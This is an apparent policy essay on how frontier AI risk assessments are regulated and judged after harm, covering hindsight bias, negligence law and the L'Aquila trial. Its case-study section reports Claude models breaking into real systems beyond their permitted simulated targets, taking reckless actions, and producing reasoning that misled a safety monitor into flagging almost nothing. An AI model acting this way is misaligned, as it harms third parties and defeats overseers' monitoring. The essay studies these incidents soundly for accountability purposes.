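New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a law that rewrote it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The rewritten act is in line with California's law, and neither specifies a method of assessment. Earlier drafts had required a third-party audit, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers dropped that requirement.

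The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its rules on summaries, false statements and removed material, but differs in a few ways that matter for audit. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. A new office within the state's financial regulator must agree to any change in the three-month schedule for reports on internal use, whereas in California the developer can set another reasonable schedule itself. The office can also write regulations, including additional reporting requirements. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

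| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers estimate likelihood? | Yes, for each systemic risk | Not expressly; they assess capabilities against their own thresholds | Same as California |
| In what form? | Numbers or words | Their choice, with a published summary | Same, but with a detailed framework |
| What must they keep, and for how long? | Descriptions of the model, tests and safeguards for 10 years; incident records for 5 | Material removed from published documents for 5 years | Same as California |
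| Who may see it? | AI Office: the full report, minus anything national security law protects. Public: a summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risk | Public: framework and summaries. Emergency office: summaries on internal use | Public: same as California. State AI office: summaries on internal use, which it may share with other agencies |

None of the three main proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act) had become law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

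### "State of the art" and "reasonable"

The glossary of the EU's Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", although Jackson and colleagues write that the Code does not define the term. Best practice means the methods that AI companies accept as the best. A developer therefore can't meet the standard just by copying its competitors, but the definition does not specify which methods qualify.

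The choice of method can change a risk estimate considerably. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, human specialists' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times that of simulated specialists. A company could defend using human specialists as the better established method or simulated specialists as the more advanced one, and the AI Office would have no agreed test for deciding between them.

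Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to settle such disputes, or when new evidence should raise the standard. They think scientific debate among a wide range of experts should determine the state of the art, not company practice alone. They propose three criteria drawn from EU law. A method must be available, meaning companies could feasibly adopt it now, proportionate, meaning it balances effectiveness and burden well, and verifiable by independent experts.

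The Bayesian network that Jackson and colleagues proposed for risk thresholds is still an illustration, so it would probably fail the availability criterion. The cyber models do better, because a company could repeat the procedure and outsiders could examine the experts' written reasons. Neither method has a record of accurate estimates, so nobody can say whether either is effective enough to justify its burden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice "remains limited".

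Eder and colleagues propose that the AI Office look for gaps in current practice, accept evidence from anyone about better methods, and announce which methods meet the criteria, with help from the EU's Scientific Panel of independent experts. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by some of the co-authors, adds that the office should keep a register of approved measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. For now, a taskforce of the Code's signatories, which the AI Office chairs, works on applying the Code consistently.

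Involving outside experts would reduce the companies' influence over their own standard, but experts have preferences too. People who know enough to judge the methods have often helped to invent one. For example, Henry Papadatos and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, who both co-wrote the paper, have worked on different methods of AI risk modelling. A panel would therefore need rules about who may vote on what.

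"Reasonable" leaves a similar gap, but a court is more likely to fill it. Whether a false statement is excusable in California and New York depends on this standard, as does how quickly a developer must update its Model Report in the EU. Judges usually settle what was reasonable after something has gone wrong, as they do in negligence cases. Until then, developers have guidance on only some points. For example, the California and New York laws don't specify how long model evaluations should take, but under the EU's Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing most of them, so a developer that allowed two weeks in all would need a good reason.

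### Should the law choose the method?

If every developer had to use the same method, regulators could compare their results directly and train auditors to check them. Developers also couldn't pick a method because it gave a favourable result. Suppose three defensible methods put a model's risk at 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.5%, and the developer has set itself a limit of 1%. A developer that may choose the method after seeing all three results can pass by using either of the first two.

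But a law could lock in a poor method. If Congress had written the method of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study into law, every operator could have legally kept repeating its inadequate treatment of common-cause failures. If a law prescribed an AI method that multiplied the probabilities of an attack's steps as if they were independent, the resulting estimates would be comparable but all too low. The think tank interface describes the EU's Code as a response to this problem, since very specific rules go out of date and very vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply.

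California relies more heavily on the developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence on which lawmakers can base later rules. Singer and colleagues consider this a sensible first step when nobody knows how fast AI will develop, and report that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. They say one of the main decisions California still faces is how detailed the companies' frameworks should be.

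So far the law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand a full assessment or to test a model, while the EU's AI Office can do both. Singer and colleagues accept that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The reports are also less useful as evidence if each company uses its own terms. If one company calls its model's risk "low" and another calls its model's risk "acceptable", a lawmaker learns little about which model is more dangerous.

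Letting developers choose their own methods also makes more work for regulators, who must judge each method before they can judge its result. Lawfare cites a report by Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate, and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

A law could instead specify the question and let developers choose the method. For example, regulators could ask every large developer for the probability that its model will contribute to a cyberattack costing more than $10 million within twelve months. Developers could use a Bayesian network, a panel of experts or any other method, as long as they recorded their choice before seeing the result. The answers would be comparable, and regulators could score them against reported incidents. Developers might neglect events outside the question, so they would still need to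 search for new scenarios. California has already defined its catastrophic events precisely, and would only have to add a time period and ask for a probability. New York's office may be able to request such estimates under its power to add reporting requirements.

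## Can an assessment be defended after harm has occurred?

A regulator that collects hundreds of estimates can score them together, but a court or an inquiry usually has one estimate and one disaster. If a developer put the risk of a major cyberattack at 1% and the attack happened, the developer can reply that a 1% risk sometimes comes true, whether the assessment was careful or careless. To tell which it was, an investigator has to work out how much they can infer about the assessment from the disaster, and then examine the assessment itself without being swayed by the outcome.

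### How much one disaster proves

Suppose that 80% of assessors are sound, and that the true risk is 1% when they report 1%. The other 20% are poor, and the true risk is 20% when they report 1%. Of 1,000 assessments that report 1%, the 800 sound ones are followed by 8 disasters and the 200 poor ones by 40. After a disaster, the chance that the assessor was sound is therefore

8 / (8 + 40) ≈ 17%

The disaster has lowered the chance that the assessment was sound from 80% to 17%. This is strong evidence of a poor assessment but not proof, because a court that condemned every assessor after a disaster would be wrong about one time in six.

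The answer depends heavily on the starting figures. If 99% of assessors were sound, the chance that this one was sound would still be 83% after a disaster. If instead the true risk behind a poor assessment were 2% rather than 20%, the chance would be 67%. Nobody knows either figure for AI, so an investigator who treats a disaster as proof of a poor assessment is assuming that poor assessments are common and very wrong.

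A quiet period reveals much less, since it raises the chance that an assessor is sound only from 80% to 83%.

The written record provides separate evidence. If reviewers' approval triples the odds that an assessment is sound, as in the earlier example of METR's endorsements, the probability that it is sound rises from 17% to 37.5%. But this increase is justified only if the reviewers would have given the same verdict without knowing about the disaster, and experiments suggest that many would not.

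### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known of these experiments in 1975. In the paper, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, students read about an unfamiliar conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes five groups of students. One group read only the background. Fischhoff told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had really happened, and asked everyone how likely each of the four outcomes had been on the background facts alone.

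| Outcome | Average from students who did not know the ending | Average from students who believed this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The students also changed their minds about which background facts mattered. Some of the rise in probability could be reasonable, since a person who learns that the British won also learns something about the two armies. Fischhoff therefore asked other participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or as strangers without that knowledge would. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. PSNet's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (2005), a US government summary, uses Fischhoff's term for this, "creeping determinism".

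FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the experiment, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them from 2025. There is stronger evidence for hindsight bias in general. A 2004 review by Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations, which is modest but clearly above zero. An inquiry should expect its members to overstate how foreseeable a disaster was, but it can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount.

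### Outcome bias

People can agree on the probability and still judge a decision more harshly because it ended badly. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart pain. The operation would add about five years to his life if it worked, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 to +3, the decision scored 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Both versions included the 8% figure, so ignorance of the odds cannot explain the gap. In the same series of studies, students who were asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings said they should not, but still took them into account.

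Professional training does not stop people from judging the same decision more harshly when the outcome is worse. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 112 anaesthetists reviewed the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was typically about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Engineers who review an AI developer's safety file after a serious attack would be doing much the same job.

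### What negligence law asks

The law of negligence tries to avoid both errors. It asks whether a defendant took the care that a reasonable person would have taken beforehand, with the information that such a person had or should have obtained. The American judge Learned Hand put this into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. A defendant is negligent if

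B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a developer could have prevented a $10 million loss by spending $150,000 on an extra safeguard. If the probability was 1%, the expected loss was $100,000 and the developer was not negligent. If it was 3%, the expected loss was $300,000 and the developer was. A juror whose estimate creeps up from 1% to 3% after hearing about the attack will reverse the verdict while applying the formula correctly.

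The formula also gives no clear answer when experts disagree about P. If defensible estimates run from 0.5% to 5%, the developer could be negligent at 5% but not at 0.5%. A court can then ask whether the developer investigated the risk enough, since investigation is itself a precaution with a cost and a benefit. Following the rest of the industry isn't a complete defence. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Hand held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

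In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether ordinary people could apply such a standard. Participants considered a city that had decided not to pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, when debris could block the river and cause a flood. The precaution was necessary if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Among participants who had only the facts the city had, 24% thought it was necessary. Among those who also knew that a flood had occurred, 57% found the city negligent. A third group also knew about the flood but was explicitly warned against hindsight, and 56% of them found the city negligent.

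Judges also show hindsight bias. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) described a lawsuit to 167 US federal magistrate judges, told each of them one of three results of the appeal, and asked which result had been the most likely. If the judges had ignored what they were told, the shares who picked the result they had been given would have added up to about 100% across the three groups. They added up to about 172%. Some legal rules may reduce the bias. In a later experiment by the same researchers, judges decided whether police had had good enough grounds for a search, and they ruled much the same way whether or not they knew that the search had turned up evidence of a crime. Those judges could compare the facts with many earlier rulings, but a judge in a case about a new AI model would have almost none.

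### The L'Aquila trial

In early 2009, hundreds of small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local technician alarmed residents with earthquake predictions based on radon gas. The government's commission on major risks sent experts to a meeting there on 31 March. They said a large earthquake was unlikely but nobody could rule it out. Earlier that day, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, had said in a television interview that the tremors were a favourable sign because they released energy, and had agreed that people should relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists do not accept that small tremors make a large one less likely.

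Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed about 300 people. On 22 October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter. It sentenced each of them to six years in prison, two more than the prosecution had requested, and ordered them to pay €7.8 million in damages.

*Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein, 2016) treats the verdict as a case of hindsight bias: the group had made an educated guess, and the court, knowing the outcome, decided that they should have known more than anyone could. Thousands of scientists had similarly objected in an open letter that nobody can predict earthquakes.

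The prosecution argued that the defendants had assessed the risk superficially and helped to reassure the public, not that they had failed to predict the earthquake. Many families in L'Aquila usually went outdoors after a tremor. Two shocks came in the hours before the main one, and relatives testified that victims had stayed in bed because of what the experts had said. The court attributed 29 deaths to this reassurance. The charge could therefore have been sound even though the earthquake was unpredictable, provided the scientists were responsible for the reassurance.

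An appeal court acquitted all six scientists in November 2014. It held De Bernardinis answerable for his own interview but reduced his sentence to a suspended two years. Italy's highest court upheld the decision in November 2015.

The appeal separated the assessment from the public statement, and only the assessment can be defended. According to a 2011 article in *Nature*, studies of other Italian earthquake zones suggested that a medium-sized shock in a series of tremors is followed by a major earthquake within days about 2% of the time. It was fair to call that "unlikely", and a city that evacuated after every such shock would do so needlessly about 49 times out of 50. But a 2% chance did not justify telling people to "relax", whether or not an earthquake followed, because sleeping away from the weakest old buildings for a few nights is little trouble.

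The official minutes of the meeting date from after the earthquake, so the scientists could not use them at the trial to prove what they had thought beforehand. A record fixed before the earthquake would have helped their defence far more.

### Punished for looking

Written analysis can also count against the people who produced it. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion to six people who had been burned when their car's fuel tank caught fire. The judge later cut this to about $1.2 billion. The plaintiffs had a 1973 memo in which an engineer valued each death in such a fire at $200,000, multiplied by 500 deaths a year, divided by 41 million cars, and got $2.40 per car.

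In a study published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 jury-eligible people versions of a case about a car maker that had left a dangerous fault unrepaired. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of the repair with the value of the lives it would save and concluded that the repair was not worth it. Jurors tended to award higher punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, against companies that had done this analysis. A company that had put a higher value on each life could face even higher awards, although such a company would repair more faults. Viscusi thought jurors were treating the company's figure as a starting point and felt that a penalty had to exceed it to have any effect.

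A hypothetical example shows how analysing a product's risks can increase a company's expected fines. A company that never analyses its product has a 1% chance each year of a fatal accident, for which a jury would fine it $10 million. If it does an analysis and fixes the faults that are cheapest to fix, the chance falls to 0.5%, but the jury would fine it $30 million for leaving the others. Its expected fine rises from $100,000 to $150,000 a year, even though it has halved the risk of an accident.

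The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable. A company that knows of a danger and leaves it in place is more culpable than one that never suspected it, and the law has long treated recklessness as worse than carelessness. But the jurors were wrong to treat a company that had not looked for dangers as innocent, because it may have chosen not to look. The study is good evidence that companies have reason to fear their own analyses will be used against them. It is weaker evidence about the size of real awards, because Viscusi's participants decided from short descriptions and did not deliberate as a real jury would.

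### How blame distorts estimates

Suppose an assessor expects ten times as much blame for a missed disaster as for a false alarm. If the probability of disaster is p, staying silent exposes her to 10 × p units of blame, and a warning exposes her to 1 × (1 − p). She will warn whenever

10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11

which is about 9%. This isn't necessarily a distortion. If a missed disaster really does ten times as much damage as a false alarm, her employer should want her to warn at 9%. But if it does only five times as much damage, the right threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, and every warning between 9% and 17% protects the assessor at the public's expense.

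Italian officials may have acted out of fear in early 2013, a few months after the L'Aquila convictions. They passed on an earthquake warning, and thousands of people in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany spent a night outdoors, but no large earthquake followed. One false alarm can't show that fear was the motive, since a good forecaster also gives warnings that come to nothing.

Within a company, an assessor may instead face pressure not to object. A delayed launch is visible at once, while a disaster may come years later, after she has left. If her managers blame her three times as much for a needless delay as for a missed disaster, she will object only when the probability of disaster exceeds 75%.

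An assessor can also adjust the number instead of the warning. If her company does not release models with a risk above 1%, and she believes the risk is 0.5% but fears blame, she can write 1.5%. Exposing her would take hundreds of scored forecasts because the probabilities are so low.

An assessor can avoid blame by calling the risk "low", because nobody can prove the word wrong. Giving the estimate only by phone protects her even more. Disclosure laws may make this more tempting, since they expose what companies write down. But leaving the estimate unwritten also prevents her colleagues from seeing and correcting it.

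### The break-ins during testing

The four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems are an unusual test, because the company had published several assessments before it knew about the break-ins. The models were taking part in security exercises built by an outside partner and were supposed to attack only simulated targets, but the environment was connected to the internet.

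The earliest incident dates from January 2026. When Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as very low in February, its logs already contained evidence of a break-in, but no one had read it. METR endorsed that rating in March, but it could not have taken account of an incident that Anthropic had not found.

The company's next assessment came close to describing the problem, but rated the overall risk as very low. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, warned that the closed environments in which the company trains and tests its models "may sometimes be misconfigured" in ways that a capable model could exploit. It acknowledged that automated monitoring did not cover most evaluations, and described a model that occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get around an obstacle, even when this could do damage. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude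 Mythos 5, the model involved in the most serious case, also rated the overall risk as very low, although it recorded that the model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals.

Three assumptions failed, and Anthropic had written them down to different degrees.

| Assumption | What Anthropic had written before the discovery | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's test environment is sealed | The instructions to the models stated it as a fact. The April warning was about Anthropic's own environments. | It was open to the internet |
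| Someone would notice a break-in | Automated monitoring did not cover most evaluations | The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months |
| Tests before release would reveal dangerous recklessness | Milder recklessness appeared in several documents | The tests gave no warning of behaviour this serious |

The most important assumption was that the partner's environment was sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the failure to a misunderstanding with the partner and reports that neither side knew of the open connection. Each could have believed that the other had checked. An entry in an assumption register, naming the person responsible for checking it, would have forced somebody to ask whether the environment was sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that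 the company had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. A programme of security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

The break-ins do not directly show that the "very low" rating was wrong, because Anthropic had limited the February report to catastrophic risks and the harm to a few organisations was far below that level. But the incidents did test parts of the argument behind the ratings, and some parts failed. The company later ran the monitoring system from its August risk report on the records of the incidents. Anthropic found that the system flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A safeguard that a model's reasoning can mislead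 in this way deserves less weight in any argument about catastrophe.

A fair reviewer also has to guard against hindsight. The April update is long and admits many weaknesses, so it is easy to pick out the two sentences that turned out to matter. One check is whether anyone raised the point at the time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a commentary from before the disclosure, argued that tests before release could not be the main means of control and that developers should rely more on live monitoring. It was mainly about models in use, not the tests themselves, so it anticipated the lack of monitoring better than the open connection.

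The decision can also be judged by what the missing precaution would have cost. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. Suppose, using invented figures, that each confirmation costs $1,000 in staff time, that one environment in 200 is open by mistake, and that an open one leads to $1 million of damage on average. The expected loss is then $5,000 per evaluation, so by Hand's formula the check was worth making, even though a probability of one in 200 would have seemed small in April. No court has ruled on the matter. But the company knew that environments could be misconfigured and that it was not watching most tests, so it could have seen the value of a cheap check without foreseeing the particular accident.

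A decision about training is easier to defend. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included some exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits. It had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy and almost none that they helped. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that stemmed from imperfect information. The choice was reasonable given the evidence at the time, if one accepts the weight Anthropic gave to usability. A stricter reviewer would reply that weak evidence about a safety measure was a reason to run more experiments before dropping it.

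Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, nine days after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted its search, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and thought the models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that they were not, and that it had relied too much on what they said they believed. An early account that shifts responsibility away from a model is convenient for its developer, but Anthropic published the correction itself. Anyone who judges an assessment in the first weeks after an accident should expect the account of what happened to change.

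Critics can get the facts wrong too. Mowshowitz wrote that Claude had had unintended internet access 141,006 times without anyone noticing, but that is the number of test runs Anthropic reviewed because the models might have had access. The four incidents involved seven runs. That small number affects how easy the incidents were to find, because the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. If it had sampled 1% at random, it would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven. Mowshowitz's underlying complaint still holds, since the company chose how much to review and took comfort from finding nothing.

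### Judging by the evidence of the day

The usual remedy is to judge how people reached a decision, using only what they knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. A reviewer needs a dated file to do this, and has to avoid letting the outcome influence how they read it. The drawbridge experiment suggests that telling reviewers to ignore the outcome achieves little. Asking them to explain how events might have turned out differently seems to help somewhat. In a 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, people who did this for scientific experiments found the reported results less inevitable.

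Withholding the outcome from reviewers is more reliable. An inquiry could give them the file as it stood on the day of release, mixed with the files of several similar models that caused no harm, and ask them to grade each one. Evidence from medicine suggests how much difference this could make. Doctors in a lung cancer screening project at the Mayo Clinic looked back at earlier X-rays of patients with tumours near the edge of the lung. In about 90% of cases, they could see the tumour that the first readers had missed. A reviewer who already knew where the tumour was would easily conclude that the first reader had been careless.

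It is hard to hide the outcome from reviewers when the disaster is famous. Few experts on AI safety could read a file on Mythos 5 without knowing what happened. Reviewers can avoid this problem by grading the assessment when the model is released and sealing the grade until it is needed. It is too late to do this for the break-ins, but an inquiry could still disguise the company and the model, and ask specialists from aviation or medicine to judge the general practice of not checking a contractor's work.

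Reviewers who don't know the outcome also lack relevant evidence. In the example at the start of this section, the disaster lowered the chance that the assessor was sound from 80% to 17%, and the investigator should take that into account. Reviewers should grade the file before learning the outcome, and the investigator should then combine their grade with the outcome. If the reviewers approved the file, the chance that the assessor was sound is 37.5%. If they knew the outcome before grading, it would influence their grade, and the investigator would count the same disaster twice.

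### Confidential reports

Aviation encourages people to report their mistakes by limiting the punishment for them. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew warned their company, but no system existed to pass the warning on to other airlines.

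Since 1976, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System has let pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, though it may still record the violation. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots the regulator has penalised in the previous five years.

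A similar system for AI might have shortened the delay in 2026. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, and found three incidents in a day. An earlier confidential warning from any developer could have prompted the same search. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and Anthropic had not noticed the January incident. Anonymity would also be harder to protect than it is for pilots, because only a handful of companies could have built the most capable models. The organisations whose systems Claude entered also had a right to know. The first two that Anthropic reached had not detected the break-in themselves, so a system that kept reports from victims would have left them exposed.

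### Safe harbours and the objection to them

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from some legal consequences if they meet stated conditions. US courts already apply a narrow one. If a company fixes a hazard after an accident, a plaintiff generally cannot use the fix as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise leave hazards in place. Lawmakers could extend the idea to risk estimates. A court could still examine everything a developer did, but the plaintiff could not cite an honest calculation of a risk as a reason for heavier punishment. This would remove the incentive to avoid assessing risks, as seen in Viscusi's experiment.

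Each of these remedies can also excuse negligence. A developer could write a thorough file, ignore it, and still claim the protection. Reviewers who see only the file may reward good writing, and the Nimrod's safety case showed that an impressive document can hide an unresolved hazard. Confidential reports can spare a company the embarrassment that would have made it change. Developers who help write the conditions will tend to choose ones they already meet.

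The rule is easier to justify if it protects the estimate rather than the decision. An honest calculation should not protect a developer that estimated a 3% risk, wrote it down and then skipped a cheap precaution. The protection should also lapse if the developer altered the record, left out evidence, or failed to check an assumption on which the whole argument rested. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have published its April warning about misconfigured environments without fear that a jury would punish it for the warning, but it would have had no protection for failing to check whether the partner's environment was sealed.

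Lawmakers can also separate compensation from blame. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was. Victims don't have to prove what was foreseeable, so hindsight bias can't affect whether they are paid, and courts can reserve punishment for developers whose assessments were bad given the evidence available at the time. The developer still has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer with $100 billion in assets causes a $1 trillion disaster, the victims recover at most a tenth of their losses, and liability gives the developer only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster.
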